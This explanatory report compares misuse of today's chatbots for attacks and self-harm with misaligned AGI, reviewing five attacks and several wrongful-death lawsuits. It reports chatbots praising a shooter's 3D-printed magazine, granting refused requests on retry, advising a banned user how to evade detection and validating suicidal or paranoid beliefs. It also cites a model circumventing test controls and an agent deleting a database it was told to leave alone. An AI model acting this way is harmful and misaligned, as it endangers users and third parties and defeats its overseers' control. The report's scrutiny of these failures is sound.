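# Using today's AI for mass violence or self-harm, and how the risk compares with misaligned AGI

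## What is the scenario, and how does it differ from the danger of misaligned AGI?

Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are computer programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from enormous quantities of text and can apply them to many tasks. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. People use these systems for writing, tutoring, solving problems and finding information, and a small number have also used them while thinking about killing other people or themselves.

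In this scenario, someone uses AI that exists now to kill or injure many people, perhaps including themselves. They might use an ordinary account or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's supervision. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. In either case, a person intends the harm, even if the idea did not start with them. The danger of misaligned AGI is different in kind because it comes from a future system, much more capable in general, that pursues goals nobody gave it.

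### Kinds of AI risk

Most attempts to classify the dangers of AI start with who or what is at fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts them largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

**Misuse** means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might get an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The condition about the developer's wishes matters a good deal in the suicide cases below.

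**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Small examples already exist. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, lists a case in which an OpenAI model under test circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure outside the test. Shah and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition, in which the system must cause the harm "knowingly", though they use that word broadly enough to include biases that a model absorbed in training.

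In an **accident**, nobody intends harm, but the system makes a mistake. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs repair. A 2026 lawsuit involves a case closer to the subject of this report. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of a 31-year-old engineer allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and that she died as a result. The claim is unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered it in court.

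**Structural harm** comes from incentives and pressures among many people, companies or states, so correcting any one of them would have changed little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. On one reading of the First World War's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

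These categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers, under pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap too, because a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it escape its developer's control.

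Removing one danger does not automatically remove the other. An AI system that faithfully does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to kill. *Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. There is no settled definition, but Shah and colleagues set the bar at matching or beating the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, a short essay in Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues that the definition hardly matters for many dangers. It says that while loss of control over AI does depend on AGI, a biological attack might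 need only a determined expert and a model that is very good at biology and mediocre at everything else. This argument shows that misuse could become serious before AGI arrives. Experiments would have to show whether any present model gives an attacker enough help.

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks into three bands of severity. The lowest covers harms to particular people or places. The middle covers catastrophes that affect at least about a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people today, but from which humanity could recover. The highest covers existential risks, which allow no recovery and so no chance to learn from the mistake. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be among the worst crimes in history, but by these definitions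 it would still fall in the lowest band. People who worry about misaligned AGI are mostly thinking about the highest band.

### Two senses of mass harm

"AI could help kill thousands of people" can mean two quite different things.

Mass harm can be single-event, meaning one attack or episode with many victims, such as a bombing or the release of a pathogen. It can also be aggregate, meaning many separate deaths or injuries that share a cause and add up to a large number, as road deaths do. If chatbots made a small share of their users more likely to die by suicide, that would also be aggregate mass harm.

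The second sense is worth taking seriously because so many people use chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that comes to about 490,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their problems, and the same review found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

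Still, even a weak effect could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that chatbots caused one additional suicide a year for every million weekly users. With 700 million weekly users, that would mean 700 deaths a year. Newspapers would not report them as a single event. Hundreds of different coroners would handle them, and each death would have other causes too, so only careful statistical studies of whole populations could show what they had in common. Those studies might also show that chatbots had prevented some deaths, which a list of individual deaths cannot show.

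Single-event harm, by contrast, depends on a rare person who has the desire, ability and opportunity to kill on a large scale. In most years the worst version does not happen, so past cases are a poor guide to the largest possible case. A weapon that spreads from person to person could do more damage than all earlier attacks combined, so estimates of the danger depend on judgements about events that nobody has seen.

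Much of the later comparison with AGI depends on whether people are counting deaths that have already occurred, which draws attention first to suicides and attacks with a handful of victims, or asking about the worst case, which draws attention to pathogens. Only the worst single events come near the scale that people fear from misaligned AGI, since separate suicides, however many, do not threaten humanity's survival. The deaths in today's lawsuits are very little evidence about the probability of an engineered pandemic, so they should not be used to argue that misuse could kill millions.

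The two dangers also call for different remedies. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. For frequent harms that each have limited effects, it recommends fast reporting and containment. For risks whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, because afterwards may be too late.

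### Information, companionship and action

A search engine returns a list of pages that the user has to sort through, compare and understand. A chatbot can tailor its answer to the user's situation and knowledge, draw on what they wrote earlier in the conversation, and answer follow-up questions, which PolitiFact singled out as part of ChatGPT's lifelike design. Some systems can also operate other software. These abilities allow a chatbot to play three roles in a violent act, each of which raises different worries.

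In the simplest role, AI is a source of information for a person who already intends to do harm and wants facts or a plan. The widow of one victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The important measure in this role is uplift, which is how much more likely the person is to succeed with AI than with other means, such as a search engine or a library. Uplift may be close to zero if a single search would have found the same answers, however shocking the transcript looks, but it may be considerable if the chatbot sorts good information from bad and corrects a beginner's errors.

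A chatbot that acts as a companion can affect a user's intention to do harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), they wrote that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but was building a relationship with their son while drawing him away from the people around him. In one exchange from the court records, which PolitiFact reproduced, ChatGPT told Adam, for example, that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas ChatGPT had "seen it all" and was "still your friend".

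Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, may be part of the explanation. Bengio and colleagues describe it as common in general-purpose AI systems. Sycophancy about a business idea can waste money, but it is much more dangerous when a user believes that his family is plotting against him or that he would be better off dead. A filter that looks for weapons instructions would not catch this, because the chatbot can reinforce such beliefs without providing any forbidden information.

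In the third role, AI acts as an agent. The World Internet Conference defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and interact with its surroundings with relatively little human intervention. In tests on simulated networks without active defenders, models with explicit instructions and network access have carried out multi-step cyberattacks on their own. The role is narrower so far in physical violence, where software can search, write code, send messages and place orders, but a person still has to handle the weapon. Agents also don't reliably follow instructions, which makes it harder to distinguish misuse from accident. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause all changes.

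A person may encounter all three roles over a few months, and a long conversation can move from one to another without an obvious break.

### The trouble with calling self-harm "misuse"

The word "misuse" fits suicide poorly because it suggests that one person is wronging another. When someone uses AI to plan a suicide, the user is also the victim, and is often in acute crisis and sometimes a child.

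In the Raine case, OpenAI's lawyers attributed Adam Raine's death, to the extent that anyone could name a cause, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. PC Gamer noted that the company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. On that reading, a suicidal teenager who talks to the chatbot about dying has broken the rules. OpenAI also argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

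Adam's parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. Carrier Management (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and they blame design choices that put engagement ahead of safety. When OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was faulting him for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

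Both sides' accounts are arguments, not findings of fact. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is evidence that a safeguard worked as designed many times, but it also suggests that the signs of danger were plain enough to trigger a response repeatedly while the conversations continued.

In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners sued OpenAI over several cases, including the death of a 15-year-old boy. They say ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations about death as freedom. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), their claims include product liability and "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide". The second claim reverses the misuse defence by accusing the company, rather than the user, of acting deliberately.

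The general surveys of AI risk don't treat these deaths as misuse either. Bengio and colleagues discuss suicide and psychosis in a chapter on human autonomy, separate from their chapters on malicious use. The World Internet Conference groups emotional dependence on chatbots with AI's slow social effects, such as changes in employment and education. Some of these deaths are arguably a small-scale form of misalignment, if a model that its developers meant to be helpful learned to please its users at the expense of their safety.

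Calling self-harm involving a chatbot "misuse" suggests that the company should detect the user, refuse the request and perhaps close the account, which could leave a desperate person with one fewer place to talk. If the product is the problem, the response is to change how the model behaves over a long and intimate conversation. "Misuse" fits best where a person uses a chatbot with a settled plan to hurt others. Self-harm is better treated separately, because the user's intention and the product's design may both contribute, and the share of each is often unclear. Anyone who adds up the harm from "misuse" therefore has to state whether suicides are included, because they could easily dominate the total.

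The explainer *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the common and correct answer that humanity must deal with both misuse and misalignment. But money and attention are limited, and deciding where they should go first requires knowing how bad the misuse of AI could get, in a single event and in aggregate, and whether it is more pressing than the danger of misaligned AGI.

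## Have people used chatbots to plan attacks?

In at least five attacks between January 2025 and February 2026, the attacker or accused attacker used a chatbot while preparing. The weapons were guns, a knife and home-made explosives. Three attackers and ten victims died, eight of the victims in one Canadian town. The amount of public evidence about how the chatbots were used varies widely. Prosecutors in Florida released thousands of messages, but the public record on a bombing in California is little more than a short passage in court papers.

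### Las Vegas, January 2025

On 1 January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He killed himself, and seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Police announced within days that he had used ChatGPT. Mother Jones, a magazine that has investigated several of these cases, reported that he was a suicidal military veteran who wanted feedback on using explosives and avoiding surveillance.

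OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave the man information already public on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. He had served in the US Army's special forces, so he probably had better sources on explosives than a chatbot, and his device was still crude. Of the five cases, this one gives the least reason to think AI made an attacker more capable.

### Florida State University, April 2025

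On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire around the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee, killing Robert Morales, 57, and Tiru Chabba, 45. Sources put the number of wounded at five (the Florida Phoenix, in WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack*, 2026), six (Fortune, 2026) or seven (Futurism, *The Florida Mass Shooter's Conversations With ChatGPT*). Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder (CBS News, *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role*). Attempted murder doesn't require that the victim was hit, so the seven counts don't show how many people were wounded. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

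This is the best documented of the five cases. The State Attorney's office gave reporters more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the oldest from March 2024. Prosecutors had listed more than 270 ChatGPT items as exhibits by July 2025, months before the press saw them, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. No jury has heard the messages, but several newsrooms have read them, so readers can compare their accounts.

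Many of the messages had nothing to do with an attack. ClickOrlando (2026) describes conversations about history, Christianity, exercise and video games, interspersed with repeated statements about suicide and references to Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. When Ikner asked about suicide, ChatGPT switched between expressing concern for him and giving clinical answers like those a web search might return. At one point it suggested a crisis line but gave no number.

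The night before the shooting, Ikner told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. The next morning he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, and ChatGPT described a lockdown, national news coverage and condolences from the president. He asked how many victims it takes to attract the media, and whether three would be enough. ChatGPT replied that three or more would almost certainly be enough, according to WTXL, a Tallahassee television station. He also asked when the student union was busiest, about shotgun ammunition, and how Florida treats school shooters.

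About three minutes before the first shot, he asked ChatGPT how to release a shotgun's safety catch. ChatGPT explained how and offered to adapt its answer if he had a different shotgun model. It had also asked what he planned to use a weapon for, but in the exchange Futurism quotes, that question was part of an offer to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition.

These questions look like preparation for an attack when read together, but most of them could individually have come from a novelist, a hunter or a frightened student. ChatGPT seems to have handled each one separately.

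The courts have not yet decided the legal consequences. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty for Ikner. The court has moved his trial from October 2026 to June 2027, as Chaney reported in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026). At a hearing in May, his lawyer had argued that the chat logs and the state's investigation of OpenAI made the case complicated, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026), but the judge disagreed.

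Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened that criminal investigation on 21 April 2026. He said that ChatGPT had given Ikner "significant advice", including on what type of gun to use, and that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, his prosecutors would charge them with murder. He subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting possible crimes. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", and that after the shooting the company had identified Ikner's account and contacted the police, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier charged nobody when he announced the investigation, and it was still open when Ikner's lawyer cited it in late May.

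Victims and their families have sued OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. One widow sued in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). In August, a survivor filed a federal suit against the company and more than a dozen of its affiliates (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

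OpenAI has asked the judges to dismiss these suits. In one motion, it argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another, which covers three suits, it argued that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Design-defect claims require a product, so if the court agrees that ChatGPT is not one, those claims could fail regardless of what the logs contain.

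### Palm Springs and Finland, May 2025

On 17 May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died, and the blast injured four other people. Prosecutors accused a second man of supplying the bomber with chemicals. According to federal court papers in that case, the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

That shows he consulted AI, but not how much he learned from it. He also had human help, if the accusation was right. Prosecutors said the second man had stayed at the bomber's house and experimented with him there.

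Three days after the bombing, a boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Finland. All three survived. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents that CNN reported and Mother Jones summarised. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing tactics, concealing evidence and mass killings. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case by spring 2026.

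A knife attack takes very little technical knowledge, so the boy's long preparation is more striking than anything he could have learned. He asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions over four months, which may mean that it was useful to him, or equally that he was obsessed and would have typed the same things into any search box. We can't tell which from the number of questions. The replies might help, but they have had much less attention.

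### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

The deadliest of the five attacks took place on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five pupils, aged 12 and 13, and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

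OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT account for violent content eight months before the attack, without telling the police. She began using a second account soon after the ban. The public knew little about what she had written until September 2026, when Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) described the contents of both accounts.

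According to that report, she discussed building and using firearms and home-made explosives, and had ChatGPT write graphic stories about mass killings. She uploaded bloody images and photographs of her self-harm. Just before the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. ChatGPT refused some of her requests at first but granted them when she tried again. In one of these exchanges, it estimated how many people an attacker with a particular gun might hit. When she told it that OpenAI had banned her, it advised her on how to avoid the company's notice in future.

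A second report, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), focused on the guns. In September 2025 Van Rootselaar sent ChatGPT a photo of a large-capacity ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. ChatGPT called it "super cute" and praised the print quality. About six weeks later, when she described a fault in the mechanism, it suggested the likely cause and offered to work out a replacement part. In December it declined to help with a rifle accessory, then recommended a material for it when she asked again. It also agreed with her that she was immoral, sadistic and fixated on death.

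These reports need some caution. Mother Jones says it reviewed material from the chat history and spoke to three people with knowledge of the matter, but it does not disclose its sources, as the Canadian Press pointed out in CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). The magazine also tells readers that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI has not answered the magazine's questions about the conversations.

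On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to let OpenAI keep the chat logs sealed in the lawsuits over the shooting. One of her reasons was that press coverage had already made many of the conversations public, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She had access to the sealed filings, so her reasoning suggests that the published quotations are genuine, although she was ruling on secrecy and did not need to check each one.

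Corley also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies. Corley was describing what the lawsuits are about, not making a finding against OpenAI. The full complaints were due to become public on 8 December, with only narrow redactions, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). They were not yet public when CityNews reported the ruling on 5 December, so the account above relies on extracts that journalists selected, presumably from among the most disturbing.

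In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, of Washington State, for conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors allege that he gave Van Rootselaar advice and money during her last six months, and that the two talked every day on Discord, a messaging platform. The alleged conversations covered mostly the same topics as her chats with ChatGPT, including how to obtain guns and kits for printing parts, and possible targets. Bryant has pleaded not guilty.

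The court documents in that case do not mention ChatGPT, but they include a statement, attributed to Bryant, that Van Rootselaar used some of her listed guns and accessories in the attack. The list included 3D-printed parts, so ChatGPT may have helped to make something that Van Rootselaar carried into the school. There is no evidence of so direct a physical contribution in any of the other cases. However, if the charges are true, Van Rootselaar could also have asked a person for help.

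### Does it matter that the information was public?

In both the Las Vegas and Florida State cases, OpenAI said in its defense that ChatGPT had given facts anyone could find on the internet. In the Florida case, it added that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The claim about the facts is probably mostly true. A shotgun's manual covers its safety catch, and a student can learn when the student union is busy by spending time there.

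A chatbot that supplies public facts can still help an attacker more than a search engine would, though how much more depends on the case. Ikner wanted an answer within minutes, and a search engine would very likely have given him one, although he might have landed on a page about the wrong gun and lost a little time. The chatbot's answer seems to have helped him only slightly more than an ordinary search would have.

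ChatGPT's contribution seems larger in the Tumbler Ridge case. Plenty of websites discuss 3D printing, but a beginner whose home-made part has failed needs to know which facts apply to it. ChatGPT asked her for details and offered to do the calculation. Before chatbots, she would probably have had to ask somebody who knew about guns, or post on a hobbyists' forum, where another member might have wondered why a teenager wanted to know. A private conversation with a chatbot removes that chance of being noticed. This argument is weaker if Bryant knew her plans and helped, as prosecutors allege.

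Corley's order also counts slightly against OpenAI. At the plaintiffs' request, she let the parties black out passages containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. There would be less reason to redact the passages if they only repeated what anyone could find with a search. But judges are careful with such material even when it is easy to find, so the redactions are only weak evidence that the passages went further.

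The defence doesn't cover affirmation. Calling a home-made ammunition magazine "super cute" is not factual information, and neither is the story ChatGPT wrote for Van Rootselaar in which an 18-year-old killer becomes an online "legend". Mass shooters often want fame, and in Florida, Ikner asked ChatGPT whether three victims would be enough to attract the media. The answer was accurate and based on public knowledge, but it may have done more harm than anything ChatGPT told him about guns.

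OpenAI has argued in the Tumbler Ridge suits that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Whatever its legal merits, the comparison leaves out an unusual feature of these conversations. The chatbot could respond to the user individually and compliment her on her handiwork, while a book has the same words for every reader.

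Uthmeier's comparison with a human accomplice also has problems, because a shop assistant who explains a safety catch to a stranger has done nothing wrong. But most people would expect the assistant to stop helping if the customer had spent the morning talking about despair, a shooting at his university and the number of victims it takes to make the news. Ikner's account already contained messages on all of these subjects when ChatGPT answered his last question. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known his plans is therefore much stronger for the preceding year than for the final few hours.

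### What threat assessment practitioners have seen

Threat assessment professionals judge whether someone who shows warning signs is moving towards violence. Many have a background in mental health or policing. In the spring of 2026, Mother Jones interviewed five leaders of the field in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. They said serious cases involving chatbots were becoming more common, although only a few had ended in an attack.

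One of the five, Andrea Ringrose of Vancouver, calls the pattern "facilitated fixation". In her field, a fixation is an obsessive preoccupation with a person, grievance or idea, and is a recognised warning sign. Ringrose describes vulnerable people who already spend their time in "unhealthy places" and want somebody to confirm that their feelings are justified. A chatbot gives them that confirmation and lets them research weapons or ways around surveillance. Within minutes, they can have a plan they could not have put together themselves.

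If she is right, speed matters because someone who needs weeks to assemble a plan has more time to lose interest, make a mistake or alarm a relative.

Another practitioner, with psychiatric expertise, had seen these effects in about half a dozen recent cases. He described the people involved as "pretty insecure" and said getting technical information from the chatbot gave them "a feeling of power". This bears on OpenAI's defence because it means information and encouragement can be hard to separate. A dry, accurate answer may reassure a user simply because they asked for forbidden help and got it.

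Some cases involve encouragement and hardly any technical help. In March 2026, a Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty to stalking 11 women and threatening them with violence. Mother Jones reports, citing court papers, that he had treated ChatGPT as his therapist and closest friend and relied on it to defend his thinking. A lawsuit over Google's Gemini alleges that the chatbot sent an armed, delusional user to the area around Miami's airport.

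The practitioners' evidence shows how a chatbot could contribute to violence better than it shows how often one does. Their files are confidential, and they mostly meet people who have already frightened somebody. They are unlikely to meet users who described a violent fantasy to a chatbot, got a sensible answer and took it no further. They also did not compare their cases with similar people who had never used a chatbot. So many people use ChatGPT that some attackers will have used it by coincidence.

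But there are more cases than the known ones. Other people can often see threats on social media, but usually only the AI company can see a user's conversation with its chatbot. Most of the half-dozen cases concerned possible violence at work, and the chats came to light only because investigators were already looking into those people for other reasons. The practitioner thought that most companies would not know to look for such chats.

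The same people were cautious about attributing violence to the technology. One told the magazine that individual cases do not prove that it can cause violence alone, because a shooter's motives are usually complex and have several sources. Van Rootselaar's history is consistent with this. She had been suicidal, doctors had hospitalised her against her will, and she spent a lot of time with violent and extremist material online. Police had come to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they had also taken guns from the house. The guns were later returned, but she did not use them in the attack.

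There were public signs too. Police had visited several times over mental health concerns, and she had made a simulation of a shopping-mall massacre on Roblox, an online games platform, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Ikner had written about suicide for more than a year, and the Las Vegas bomber was also suicidal. Suicidal feelings have been a core factor in many mass shootings since long before chatbots. This makes it implausible that a chatbot turned a contented person into a killer, but it is harder to rule out that one made a dangerous person more dangerous.

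### What would have happened without AI?

| Attack | Casualties | Help sought | What the chatbot did | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Attacker died; 7 injured | Explosives, avoiding surveillance | Gave public information and warnings, by OpenAI's account | Police, OpenAI |
| Florida State, April 2025 | 2 killed; 5, 6 or 7 wounded | Guns, timing, media attention | Answered; sometimes expressed concern | Chat logs from prosecutors |
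| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Attacker died; 4 injured | Explosives | Little known | Federal court papers |
| Finland, May 2025 | 3 wounded | Stabbing tactics, hiding evidence, past killings | Little known | Finnish court documents, reported by CNN |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 killed, 27 injured; attacker died | Guns and gun parts, explosives, violent stories | Refused some requests, then helped; offered praise | Chat material seen by Mother Jones |

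All five attackers used kinds of weapons that others had used to kill more people long before chatbots existed. A gunman murdered 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal in 1989, and McVeigh, whom Ikner kept bringing up, killed 168 people in 1995. No known case so far has a death toll that would have been impossible without AI.

It is still possible that fewer people would have died without ChatGPT. Part of any effect it had would be technical, meaning that it left the attacker better prepared. That part looks very small at Florida State. It may be larger at Tumbler Ridge, if ChatGPT's advice left Van Rootselaar with equipment that worked better, but the Canadian authorities have not yet published details of the weapons she used.

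The other part is the decision to attack, and chat logs are weak evidence about it. Someone who spends eight months asking for stories about massacres may be working up to one, or may be keeping the idea a fantasy for most of that time. Nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Van Rootselaar might have turned to a rival product, spent more time talking to Bryant, or lost interest.

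This second part could easily matter more. Slightly better preparation might add a victim or two to an attack that was going to happen anyway. But if months of agreeable conversation led someone to carry out an attack they otherwise wouldn't have, the chatbot's counterfactual effect includes every death in it, even if the weapon was ordinary. On the present evidence, chatbots are more likely to have increased the number of attacks of a familiar size than to have made any single attack much larger. However, five cases among hundreds of millions of users are far too few to show whether chatbots have increased the number of attacks at all.

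## Could chatbots cause self-harm on a mass scale?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it is the source of the 0.07% figure, mentioned earlier, for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, the group with signs of suicidal planning or intent came to 1.2 million people.

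These still appear to be the company's latest public estimates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the percentages have not changed, the suicide group would now be about 1.35 million people.

The estimates are based on what people type. They don't distinguish between users who were suicidal long before opening the app, users the chatbot made worse, and users it talked out of an attempt. They also don't include attempts or deaths. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because someone in a long crisis may be counted week after week.

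Rare events are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one user in 1,000 were planning suicide, and a detection system caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other users, slightly more than half of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI did not give error rates in its announcement, so the true share could be well below 0.15%. It could also be higher, because many people hide suicidal thoughts or only hint at them.

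### How a conversation could make a crisis worse

Psychiatrists and other researchers have proposed a fairly consistent account of how the harm might happen. It starts with people telling chatbots things they have told nobody else, partly because a chatbot is always available. In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, reported in Russian by 24tv.ua's *Молодежь все чаще обращается к ИИ вместо психологов*, 34.1% had used AI for help with their mental health. Of those, 58.4% mentioned its constant availability, and 49.6% thought it judged them less than people do. Researchers in London, whose review *Исследование* (2026) summarises, also in Russian, point out that such a relationship is one-sided. The user confides in software that produces sympathetic replies but has nothing at stake and is accountable to nobody.

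People tend to like agreement, so a developer that trains a model on its users' approval can easily make the model's replies sycophantic. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research finding that users prefer and trust sycophantic answers, and that these answers make them more confident in their existing beliefs and less willing to make up after a quarrel.

The next step is reinforcement. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so once it has accepted a false belief, that belief shapes its later replies. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes one version of this, an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot fails to correct a delusion and also helps to build it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) adds hallucination, the tendency of language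 models to make things up. A user who thinks he is under surveillance may receive invented evidence for it. A suicidal user might believe that his family would be better off without him, and a sympathetic reply could make that belief seem reasonable.

Finally, the user may withdraw from other people, leaving fewer friends and relatives to disagree with the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal may come before the more obvious signs. A test based on a single question and answer would miss most of this.

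The account is plausible, but the steps don't always occur together. In the survey of young Americans, those who used AI for emotional support were 50% more likely than others to also turn to friends, and 63% more likely to turn to family. Withdrawal may happen in the worst cases, but it doesn't seem to be typical.

### Three lawsuits

The same law firm, Edelson PC, brought the best-known cases and has an interest in presenting them as strongly as possible. Courts have not yet decided whether its allegations are true.

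Adam Raine's parents allege every step of the account above. Edelson PC (2026) says that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, drew him away from his family, validated his suicidal thoughts and eventually gave him specific instructions. OpenAI denies responsibility.

In the second case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the family's home in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions over months of conversation and validated his belief that his mother was a threat to him. Hindustan Times also reports the claim that the chatbot failed to guide him towards professional help. If these allegations are right, a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions about another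 person can turn a suicidal crisis into a homicide.

Jonathan Gavalas, 36, of Jupiter, Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. His family's lawyers say the conversations became romantic within days. Gemini allegedly told him that it was conscious and that he had to free it, and sent him on "missions". He died by suicide on 2 October, after the chatbot allegedly presented death as a way for them to be together.

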